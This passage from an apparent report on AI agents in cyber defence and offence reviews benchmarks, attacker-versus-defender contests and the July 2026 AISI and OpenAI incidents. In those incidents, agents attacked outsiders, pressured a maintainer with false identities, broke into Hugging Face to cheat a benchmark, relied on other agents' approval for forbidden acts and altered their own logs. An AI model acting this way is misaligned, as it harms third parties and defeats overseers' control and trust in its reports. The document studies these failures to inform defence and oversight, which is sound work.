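AIDA's high score also reflects a weakness in the test, which uses F1 and so gives every attack alert equal weight. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of web scanning, and AIDA missed only three of those. It missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts for an attacker gaining higher privileges. A SOC would care far more about that alert than about any one of the 126 produced by a search for hidden web directories, and it would need only one or two of the 126 to learn about the scan.

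### When the agent acts on its verdict

Triage tests stop at the decision to escalate. *OpenSec* (2026) also lets the agent contain the threat, in scenarios that include misleading evidence. GPT-5.2 took containment action in all 40 of its episodes and always identified the real threat, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of identification alone. But in 33 episodes (82.5%) it also took at least one wrong action, such as cutting off something harmless. It checked trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions.

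*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares automatic containment with human review in a simulation based on a model's verdicts on 73 attack cases.

| Result | A person reviews every alert | Software acts on confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Wrongful actions per day | — | 2 of 16 |

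Automation was three times as fast by median containment time, but the median covers only the attacks that each method contained. The automatic version contained fewer because it closed any alert that the model classified as harmless, including alerts about real attacks. Requiring more confidence before acting reduced wrongful actions only from 2 to 1.3 a day.

### Measures that need to be read together

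A useful test of a blue agent needs at least four measures, because an agent can do well on any one of them while defending badly.

| Measure | What to record | How a bad defender could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect and contain | Minutes from the attacker's first action, with missed attacks reported alongside | By catching only the easy attacks |
| False actions | Wrongful isolations, restorations and blocks per day | By never acting |
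| Service kept running | Work that users complete, compared with a normal day | By ignoring an intruder who only copies data |
| Attacker's progress | Machines, accounts and data the attacker reaches | By disconnecting everything |

CAGE 4 covers parts of the last three but adds them into one number, so a defender that restores too often can get the same score as one that lets the attacker do damage. A test should also include long periods with no attacker, in roughly the proportion a SOC would see. The PocketAgents experiment had no such periods.

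Results for two crude defenders, one that does nothing and one that isolates every suspicious machine, would help readers interpret the scores. The test should also repeat each run and use several attackers, because chance and the choice of attacker greatly changed the CAGE 4 results. Even then, an attacker that follows a script or exists only in recorded logs doesn't adapt when blocked, so its progress may understate what a live opponent could achieve.

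## What happens when attacking and defending agents meet

Researchers disagree about whether AI agents help attackers or defenders more. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) summarises the case for attackers: an attacker needs only one working exploit and can fail many times, while defenders have to stop every attempt without breaking their own services. But defenders know their network, can prepare before an attack and have administrator rights on every machine. In the few experiments with agents on both sides, which side has the advantage depends largely on where the defender is placed and what counts as a successful defence.

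### Three placements for a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, describes the most detailed of these experiments. The attacker in every contest was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the CAI harness.

The study used three tiers of test network, each more realistic than the last. The lowest tier was a pair of practice labs from the training company Hack The Box. Opus 4.5 took all five flags in the two-machine lab in 77 minutes, and Opus 4.6 took 14 of 27 in the 15-machine lab. Another run reached 19, but the researchers rejected the extra five because the agent had found published solutions. The labs don't let outsiders install their own agents, so the team tested defenders only on the other two tiers. One was MHBench, the set of simulated networks from the Incalmo study. The other was a pair of private exercises from CYBER RANGES, which supplies training networks to armed forces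 and governments.

On MHBench, the team tried three placements of defending agents on a network of six machines and another of 30. A chokepoint agent protected one machine on a likely route of attack. Per-machine agents each protected one machine and did not coordinate. A manager agent had full access to every machine. The attacker had an hour each time.

| Defender | Flags taken, small network (of 6) | Flags taken, large network (of 30) |
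|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One chokepoint agent | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| One agent per machine | 0 | 0 |
| One manager agent | 0 | 0 |

The researchers tested each placement with two models, Opus 4.6 and the much smaller alias2-mini, and got almost identical results. They report that the best placements cut the attacker's success from 100% to 0% on both networks. But on the large network, the undefended attacker had captured only 20 of the 30 flags, so its success fell from 67% to 0%.

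Chokepoint agents did badly because the networks had too many equivalent routes. The small network had two web servers with the same weakness, so the attacker used the unprotected one. The large network had ten such servers. Protecting one kept the attacker from capturing two flags, but only because the agent's faulty firewall rules cut the server off from everyone, including the agent. Another chokepoint agent guarded a database that the attacker never reached. The study reports a 33% success rate for that agent because it counts as successes the ten flags that the attacker also missed with no defender present.

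The manager was usually the cheaper of the two successful placements, with model fees of $1.31 to $6.41 a session, compared with $2.15 to $63 for per-machine agents. But a single agent with full access to every machine can break them all at once.

That risk matters here because disconnecting the network would also have held the attacker to zero flags, and the study doesn't report whether the services stayed up. The defenders had instructions to keep them running, but on the large network the firewall rules in both successful placements left "every server unreachable", and the study doesn't report whether legitimate users could still get through.

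The timing also favoured the defenders, who finished securing the small network within 15 minutes. Without a defender, the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag. These runs therefore mostly measure how fast an agent can secure a network, and provide little evidence of how well it removes an intruder who is already inside.

### Two professional exercises

The CYBER RANGES exercises had firewalls, monitoring systems and traces of earlier break-ins. One modelled a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency with connected networks. The defenders started 30 minutes before the attacker, with administrator passwords, a full description of the network and access to its monitoring. The attacker knew only the addresses of the outer systems.

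| Exercise | Defender | Length of attack | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16 |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
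| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

In the company exercise, the Opus defender changed every password in the domain but left the monitoring system on its default password. That system had recorded the defender's commands, including a new administrator password. The attacker found the password there and took over the domain.

The researchers report that this defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45%, from 11 to six. That compares one defended session with the more successful of the attacker's two undefended sessions. The other undefended session also ended with six compromised machines, partly because some workstations crashed. The researchers also report that the defender tripled the time to compromise, from about four hours to 12. But those figures are the lengths of whole sessions, and the attacker had taken over the domain about four and a half hours into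 the defended one. Some of the remaining time may be due to a fault in the attacker's harness, which lost passwords and earlier findings when it summarised sessions longer than eight hours.

alias2-mini noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus, and removed malware that Opus had missed. It then ran 66 agents in parallel, but none of them changed the domain passwords or secured the monitoring system. In the fourth hour it disabled password logins on its own machine without setting up another way in, and so locked itself out for good. The lockout makes a memorable failure, but it probably didn't decide the result. The attacker had already copied the domain's passwords less than two hours into the attack.

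The attacker failed to get into the two-organisation network against either defender. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, already in place before either agent started, kept it out. Opus detected the attack after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. alias2-mini never detected it. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, and it watched the internal network while the attacker worked on the outer systems.

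The alias2-mini run was therefore close to an undefended one, which makes the Opus result less impressive. The network held out for nearly five hours while its defender was looking in the wrong place, so it might have held out for seven without Opus. The attacker also had about 48 hours to take 16 machines, but less than seven in the Opus run, where it took none. In an undefended session of just over four hours, the attacker took three machines, all firewalls.

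The study includes only one run of each defended set-up. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so it was easier to detect than a careful intruder would be. The paper declares no competing interests, but some of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and alias2-mini, or for CYBER RANGES. Both companies could benefit from the conclusions that cyber ranges need live defenders and that a small model can serve as one.

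The researchers argue that live defenders will keep ranges difficult as models improve, because both sides get the better model. That works only if the two sides stay fairly evenly matched, since a range is as uninformative when a manager agent holds every attacker to zero flags as when every attacker can finish it.

### Twenty-three matches with agents on both sides

Balassone and colleagues also work with Alias Robotics and CAI, but their study measured whether services stayed up. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a Hack The Box platform, where two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had a red agent to attack the other's machine and a blue agent to protect its own, all running Claude Sonnet 4. Each blue agent had full control of its team's machine, and each red agent had only the address of the opponent's.

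With two teams per match, the study has 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. Red agents got into the opponent's machine in 13 of the 46 attacks (28.3%). The study compared that rate with the rate of successful defence under three different definitions.

| Definition of success for the defence | Teams (of 46) | Rate | p-value against the attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% | 0.019 |
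| Also kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Also kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

If any patch counts as a successful defence, defence looks almost twice as successful as attack, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This advantage disappears when the service must also stay up. Blue agents often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote logins, and lost points when the service failed.

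In one match, on a machine called Jaeden, both blue agents patched a vulnerability, so both defences succeeded by the loosest definition. But both red agents also got in, and the two teams kept only 85 and 143 of the 200 points for availability, so neither defence met the stricter definitions.

With so few matches, the comparison could easily have missed a large advantage for attackers, so the lack of a significant difference under those definitions doesn't show that attack and defence are equally hard. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-point lead for defence to a 29.7-point lead for attack.

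A more basic problem with comparing these rates is that patching and breaking in are different tasks, so one side's success doesn't imply the other's failure. If defence counts as successful whenever the red agent fails to get in, it succeeded in 33 of the 46 cases (71.7%). Eighteen teams (39.1%) kept the opponent out and the service fully available, 11 of them without a patch. Only six red agents (13.0%) captured a flag, so by that measure the attack success rate is slightly below even the strictest defence rate.

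Patching did not clearly protect the teams that did it. Opponents got into eight of the 25 patched machines (32%) and five of the 21 unpatched ones (24%). Counting patches therefore seems a poor way to measure defence, because an agent can fix one hole while its opponent uses another. These results don't show that patches are useless, since some may have come after the break-in, and a flaw that is easy for a blue agent to find is probably easy for a red agent too.

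The matches provide only limited evidence about real networks. Fifteen minutes per match left little time for a long attack, 12 of the 23 matches ended in a draw, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. The researchers consider their statistical test cautious, but it treats the 46 teams as independent. Both teams in a match faced the same machine, so the results give less information than 46 separate trials would.

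### Turning two aims into one score

Contest organisers must decide how much an intrusion matters compared with an interrupted service. DARPA, the US defence research agency, faced this choice with its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs patched their own software while attacking one another's. The programme's manager hoped to hasten the end of attackers' inherent advantage (DARPA, 2016).

As *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) explains, a program's score for each service was a product:

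$$\text{score}=\text{availability}\times\text{security}\times\text{evaluation}$$

A service's score was the product of its availability, its security and a third factor. Security was 2 if no opponent had exploited the service and 1 if one had. A program could not win by shutting everything down, because zero availability gave a score of zero. But an intrusion only halved the score, so a program could sometimes do better by leaving a hole open than by patching it. If a patch cut a service's availability from 100 to 45 and the third factor stayed the same, the patched service would earn $45\times2=90$, while the unpatched one would earn $100\times1=100$ even after an opponent exploited it. The 2019 paper warns that reducing security to one number can encourage bad practice in this way.

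*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, another Alias Robotics study (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), awards points instead. A team gets 100 points for a user-level flag, 200 for full control and 13 for each round in which its service stays up, with penalties for failures. The software checks services every minute. If each check counts as a round, a team can earn $20\times13=260$ points for uptime in a 20-minute match, nearly as many as the $100+200=300$ for completely taking over the opponent's machine. A cautious team can therefore score well without stopping any attacks if its opponent is weak.

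In the main comparison, each of the three models tied in 40% to 50% of its matches. In a smaller comparison of harnesses on two machines, the coding agents Gemini CLI and Qwen Code lost every match. Each ran a model from its own developer, so the losses can't be attributed to the harness alone.

### Carnegie Mellon's leaderboard

A contest between one attacker and one defender can't show whether the winner is strong or the loser weak. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, including members of the Incalmo team, are building a leaderboard where many attackers can face many defenders across whole networks. Adiga's *Establishing Systems Level Competitive Leaderboards for Network Security* argues that existing benchmarks test isolated puzzles and miss what happens between machines.

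*The Cyber Autonomy Arena* (Singer, Adiga and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way to describe attackers and defenders, software that lets both run on different networks without being rewritten, and a standard format for specifying new networks. With these, a researcher could change only the harness on one side and keep the model and network the same. Neither *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* nor the 23-match study allows that comparison, because both used CAI for attack and defence.

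Adiga reports early evidence that language-model defenders can stop language-model attackers, but gives no success rates, so the evidence doesn't yet show which side has the advantage.

The leaderboard will also need to report results for each pairing of attacker and defender as well as an overall rank, because a defender's score can depend heavily on the attacker, as it did in CAGE 4. Rice and colleagues point out that CAGE 4's organisers tested the best defenders from the top four teams against stealthier and more aggressive attackers. But CAGE 4's public leaderboard ranks defenders only by their results against the standard attacker.

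### Using replayed attacks to strengthen a network

Attacking and defending agents can also meet indirectly, when a defender prepares for a repeat of an earlier attack. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that designs a defence, installs it on a copy of the network and repeats the attack. Each copy runs real firewall and router software, and the rule-based emulator Caldera carries out the attack. Caldera follows the same script each time, so a better result comes from the new defence rather than a weaker attack.

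One agent suggests a change, such as a firewall rule or stricter file permissions, and another writes it as device commands. A critic checks the commands and can send them back for revision. After the replay, a judge agent compares the share of attack steps that succeeded before and after the change. A defence counts as successful only if that share falls and the compromised machine can still reach both an internal address and a website.

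The tests covered three networks and four kinds of attack, with GPT-5.4 mini in every role. Each of the three versions of the harness made about 600 attempts.

| Version | Successful defences | Cost per attempt | Cost per successful defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 10.7% | $0.09 | $0.84 |
| Separate agents, no revisions | 38.6% | $0.22 | $0.57 |
| Separate agents with a critic | 46.7% | $0.47 | $1.01 |

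The last column shows the average cost per working defence, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. The full system is the most reliable, but the version without revisions costs less per working defence. Repeated attempts narrow the gap between the single agent and the full system. In runs of up to ten attempts, the single agent found at least one working defence 78% of the time, compared with 98% for the full system. These results are good evidence that dividing the work helps a small model, but they don't show that a stronger model would need the same help.

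Placement mattered, as it did on MHBench. Tightening settings on the machines themselves worked in 63.3% of attempts, while filtering traffic on network devices worked in only 5.8%. Frydman and colleagues found that many of the filters were correctly written but sat at the wrong point in the network or came after a rule that had already let the traffic through. The critic could not catch these mistakes by reading the commands, because they showed up only in the replay.

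Combining the full system's accepted defensive changes lowered the share of successful attack steps by about 52 percentage points, and most of the reduction came from the first four changes.

The team states that these results apply only to an attacker that never adapts. Some defences blocked particular programs that the script used, and a live agent could switch to different ones. Even some scripted attacks did this when the restriction left an equivalent tool available. Two connectivity checks also can't show whether an accounting system or a hospital's records system still works. COHORT is therefore better suited to rejecting defences that fail against a known attack than to certifying that a network is safe. Its developers expect engineers to review every change before it is applied.

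### What a fair contest would have to equalise

None of these experiments compares defending agents with the defence an organisation would otherwise have. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compares a defending agent with no defender, but most companies already have security staff and automatic rules. Researchers would need four kinds of contest to find out whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The success rates below are invented to show why.

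| | Ordinary defence | Agent defends |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker succeeds | 20% | 10% |
| Attacking agent succeeds | 60% | 30% |

In this example, the attacker's success rate rises from 20% to 30% when both sides switch from ordinary methods to agents, so AI helps the attacker more than the defender. A defending agent still halves the attacker's success rate in both rows, so a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that AI favours defence.

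A fair test of attackers against defenders, like a fair comparison of two harnesses, gives both sides equally capable models, the same token budget and equal preparation. If one side gets 30 agents and the other gets one, the result may reflect the difference in computing power. The alias2-mini defenders worked from instructions written for Opus, which may have put the smaller model at a disadvantage.

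The two sides don't need equal access to the network, since real defenders have administrator rights that intruders lack. But the contest should vary that access and the defender's head start. A defender might begin 30 minutes early in some runs, at the same time as the attacker in others, and after the attacker has taken a machine in the rest. Attacks should run for the same length of time with and without a defender. The agents also need separate computers. In an early run of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker read the defender's instructions on their shared computer and found the administrator passwords.

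Intrusions and lost service need separate scores, as they do in tests of defenders alone. The organisers should also decide before the first run how much of each is acceptable. Anthropic has entered Claude in security competitions partly to compare it with students and professionals. These include the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams defend networks against live attackers. Human teams could provide the ordinary defence in the left-hand column.

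Each pairing also needs many more runs. If a defender keeps every attacker out in a single run, its true failure rate could still be as high as 95% at the usual confidence level. To show that the rate is below 10%, it would need about 29 clean runs in a row, since:

$$(1-0.10)^{29}\approx0.047$$

On the small MHBench network, 29 one-hour runs with an Opus manager would cost about $81 in model fees for the defender, plus the attacker's fees. That is cheap enough to repeat the runs with several attackers, including at least one that changes its methods after the defender blocks it.

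## Whether agents stay in scope and who may use them

A skilled red agent is useful to a company only if it keeps to the systems and actions the company has authorised. In July 2026, AISI and OpenAI each found that agents they were evaluating had acted against outsiders who had not agreed to be tested. Criminals were also using published penetration-testing harnesses in real attacks, which intensified a dispute over who should have such tools.

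### Five places to put a limit

Suppose a company authorises a test of its online shop. The shop takes payments through an outside provider, which has not agreed to the test. While searching the shop's server, a red agent finds a password for the provider's system. Five kinds of limit could keep the agent from using the password.

| Where the limit sits | What it can prevent | Cost to an authorised test |
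|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Actions the model recognises as harmful or unauthorised | The model may refuse legitimate work |
| The instructions | Misunderstandings about what the owner allows | Very little |
| The harness's permissions | Particular actions, even on a machine in scope | Useful actions that nobody listed have to wait for approval |
| The network | Contact with any system off the list | The agent can't download tools or use the internet as an intruder would |
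| A person who can stop the run | Anything the person notices in time | Wages and delays |

A model's training applies in every harness and can cover situations nobody listed. For example, a well-trained model might leave a password alone because it belongs to another company. But a model usually can't verify that a test is authorised, so training it not to help attackers also makes it refuse legitimate testers. Claude Code and MAPTA declined to take part in the Stanford test for this or a similar reason. Model providers also run classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests, and these can block legitimate testers too. OpenAI's safeguards kept GPT-5 out of the Incalmo study.

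Instructions are the easiest limit to set. Telling the model in one sentence that a payment provider is off limits, for example, prevents any misunderstanding about that target, but it works only if the model follows the instruction.

Permissions apply whether or not the model follows its instructions. Code in the harness can reject a request to log in to the provider. It can also allow some actions on a machine and block others. For example, it can let the agent read the shop's customer records but not delete them, much as PocketAgents allowed its defenders only to block traffic. However, the harness checks the agent's requests, and a program the agent has written may do more than is apparent from the request.

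A firewall outside the agent's control covers that case, because it drops traffic to the provider whichever program sends it. However, it can't distinguish a harmless action from a destructive one on a machine the agent is allowed to reach. The firewall also makes the test less realistic, since real intruders can use the whole internet.

A person watching the agents can catch problems that nobody foresaw. Constant observation was practical in the Stanford test, which ran a few agents on one network, but one observer can't follow hundreds of agents at once.

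### AISI's test in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI was running seven models to compare a new cyber range with an older one. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' maximum capability. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

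The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring. AISI had no monitor watching the evaluation itself, and one might have caught the behaviour days earlier.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). If the runs had been independent, a gap that size would probably not be due to chance. But they weren't entirely independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

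AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. It says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend. The incident is therefore good evidence against relying on training alone. It doesn't show whether clear instructions would have worked, or whether the sandbox around the agents would have held, since none of them tried to break out.

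The cause was partly a mistake in the prompt, which in some runs made the challenge appear unsolvable within its intended limits. But other agents had everything they needed for the intended solution and still went beyond it. AISI also can't say when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people. The timing matters for understanding the models, but a firewall would have blocked the traffic regardless.

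AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access in its ranges instead of allowing it by default. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

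OpenAI's incident was much larger, and its agents did have instructions and network limits. In early July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark was scored so that they could cheat on it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

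According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the credentials.

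Hugging Face itself detected the attack, using a system in which a language model triages security alerts. Analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company says took hours instead of the usual days. This is a rare success for defensive agents on a live network, although the company gives no false-alarm rate. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and linked it to the attack the next day.

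#### Why the instructions did not hold

The instructions said that agents should use only the specified flaw and that any other approach would fail the task. METR found that the agents understood this and recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. A few refused, and others looked to their peers for permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated over an unauthorised action and then went ahead because another agent had approved it. A harness with several agents therefore needs a rule about whose approval counts, and code to enforce it.

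Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had no accepted way to report that a task could not be done. Penetration testers often face the same problem, because a well-defended network may have no weakness they can exploit within the scope.

Instructions still seem to affect how often agents misbehave. When OpenAI later gave the models ExploitGym tasks with its production ChatGPT harness and system prompt, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the effect of each is unknown. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so this figure comes from OpenAI alone.

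A hundredfold improvement may be enough for a small test but not for a large one. Suppose that one run in 100 would leave its scope, and that better instructions reduce this to one in 10,000. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ runs is:

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

The chance of at least one violation is then about 0.1% for a company that runs ten tests and about 63% for a laboratory that launches 10,000 agents. The real risk could be higher when agents communicate, because one agent's violation can lead others to join in.

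#### Why the other limits did not hold

Hard limits also failed, because OpenAI's restrictions on the agents' network access contained flaws that the company didn't know about. The incident is therefore a stronger argument for several independent barriers than for network limits themselves. OpenAI says its new controls should prevent a single compromised component from giving access to the internet or to other internal networks.

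People also had chances to stop the agents, but a stop control is of little use if the people in charge of it don't know when to use it. An internal team saw some of the behaviour in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

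OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. The company says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

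The new controls have a cost. OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

METR's account has limits. Its investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them. Those agents made mistakes, and the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR states that it disclosed in the report any removal important to the conclusions.

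### Published harnesses in real intrusions

In both incidents, agents went beyond what their operators wanted. Scope rules inside the harness don't help against a criminal operator, who can remove them.

Criminals have adopted several harnesses made for legitimate testing. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with its incident-response business Mandiant, describes highly automated intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar penetration-testing frameworks. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Chinese-speaking attackers used another framework, Cairn, against at least 19 organisations and gained access or obtained data at ten. Investigators may not know about every failed attempt, so these figures don't give a success rate.

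The release of a third harness, CyberStrikeAI, proved hard to reverse. Its public page carried an instruction to use it only on systems the user owned or had permission to test. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), attackers used it anyway, including in a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The security company ThreatBook bought the project in September and withdrew the open-source version in November. By then, users had made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub, and some independent copies are still available.

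Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* gives a first-hand account of the ransomware case in which agents broke through a company's defences in under ten hours. The attacker used more than 50 known techniques and said during ransom negotiations that the tools were leading AI models and harnesses built for attacks. A criminal's negotiating claim is weak evidence of which tools were used, and the account doesn't show that the attack required a published harness.

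#### The dispute over release

Researchers have good reasons to publish their harnesses. A small organisation that can't afford a professional assessment can run an open harness on its own network. Publication also lets other researchers check claimed results, which is the purpose of Cochise and its public logs. Attackers may not need anyone else's harness. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder who built one from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions, then used it to compromise thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

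The main argument against publishing a ready-made harness is that it helps people who could not have built one. Italy's cyber security agency, quoted by The Hacker News, warned that these tools let poorly organised attackers achieve results that used to depend on skilled operators. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users now stood out by how they orchestrated AI rather than by their technical skill. If the ability to orchestrate AI is scarce, a published harness supplies it. However, Anthropic's sample includes only people it caught, and the most careful attackers may behave differently.

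The harm from releasing a harness depends on how much it adds to the models that attackers can get. A harness like Incalmo could have greatly helped an attacker with a model at the level of Sonnet 4. On short web tasks, the newest models do nearly as well in a plain agent as in a specialised harness, so withholding a harness for those tasks would achieve much less. The reported intrusions don't settle how much harnesses help attackers, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have managed with a plain agent.

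Timing also favours attackers. An intruder who finds a weakness with a harness can use it the same day, while a defender who finds it with the same harness still has to repair it, and may need to test the repair and schedule downtime. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing a harness's architecture and results but sharing its exploit library only with people they have vetted. They have to decide this before release, because CyberStrikeAI's owner could not withdraw copies that were already distributed.

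### Vetted access to cyber models

Model companies can control access more tightly than harness publishers can, as long as the model stays on the companies' own servers. OpenAI reserves its more permissive cyber models, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, for users it has vetted. These models are meant to refuse less of the work of approved testers and defenders, while ordinary users get a model with strict safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Palo Alto Networks and other large technology companies access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix security flaws.

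An analyst studying an intrusion and a criminal planning one may submit the same malicious code, and a classifier that reads only the request can't tell them apart. A provider that has vetted the analyst's employer and purpose can treat the two differently. It can also monitor how approved customers use the model and withdraw their access, which is impossible once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model.

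Critics object that such gates hinder defenders more than attackers, and Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence for this. When it began investigating the July attack, the company sent the attacker's commands to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

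Hugging Face pointed out that its attacker faced no such restrictions. The attackers were OpenAI's own agents, running with the cyber classifiers off, though Hugging Face had suspected either a hosted model whose user had defeated the safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model. METR thinks those classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. So the same kind of safeguard that hampered the defenders might have prevented much of the attack if OpenAI had left it on. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

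The case does show that vetting has to happen before an emergency, because a company that applies for access during an intrusion may lose hours it can't spare. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves, but a hospital or small manufacturer may have neither the computers nor the staff. Those organisations are also less likely to be invited into a programme like Glasswing, although they may need the help more than a large technology company does.

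Gates also become less useful as freely available models catch up. Google expects open-weight models to match the current cyber abilities of leading models within six to twelve months, and notes that attackers can remove these models' safeguards. When Glasswing began, Unit 42 estimated that attackers would have the same capabilities within a year. Five months later, its spokesman Rubin told CyberScoop that it was already seeing "the early waves of this threat".

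Vetted access is best seen as giving defenders a head start of some months, which is worth having if they use it to find and repair weaknesses. If most of them are still waiting for approval when a comparable open-weight model appears, vetting will have delayed the defenders it was meant to help.

### What a buyer or supervisor can ask for

An organisation that buys an automated test can't inspect the model's training, but it can ask for evidence that the other limits work.

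- **Written scope.** The document should list the permitted systems, accounts and actions, and name outside services that the agent might come across, such as the payment provider. It should also say that "no weakness found within scope" is an acceptable result, and the harness should have a way to report it. In both July incidents, agents that believed they had no permitted solution looked for a forbidden one.

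- **Enforced network limits.** The supplier should show that something outside the agent's control blocks traffic to systems off the list. A buyer can check this before the test by having the supplier send a harmless request to an out-of-scope machine that the buyer owns. If the agent needs tools from the internet, the supplier can install them beforehand.

- **Logs that the agent can't change.** METR found altered records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The alterations it found were small tests, but they show that an agent's own record isn't sufficient evidence. The buyer should also keep logs from the network and the target machines, and compare them with the supplier's.

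- **Cleanup.** The supplier should list every account, file and setting that the agent created or changed, and someone should check the list against the logs. Passwords that the agent found need replacing even if it never used them. After its own incident, AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

- **A stop control.** The contract should name the people who can stop the test at any hour and say what they should do when they are unsure. They should rehearse it, and check that stopping the agent also stops any programs it has started on other machines. OpenAI's 30-minute rule may be too slow for a company's network, given that the agent in the Cato Networks test gained full administrative control in 40 minutes.

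- **A retest after changes.** A supplier that switches to a new model or rewrites its harness is selling a different agent, even if the product keeps its name. The two models in AISI's test left their limits at very different rates, and OpenAI's models behaved very differently in its production harness. The retest should take place on a practice network that includes an out-of-scope machine worth attacking and at least one task with no permitted solution.

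A single retest in which the agent stays in scope is weak evidence that it will do so reliably. To show with 95% confidence that an agent leaves its scope in fewer than 1% of runs, a supplier would need 299 runs without a violation, since $0.99^{299}\approx0.0495$. That is feasible on an automated practice network, and a buyer can reasonably ask how many runs the supplier has done.
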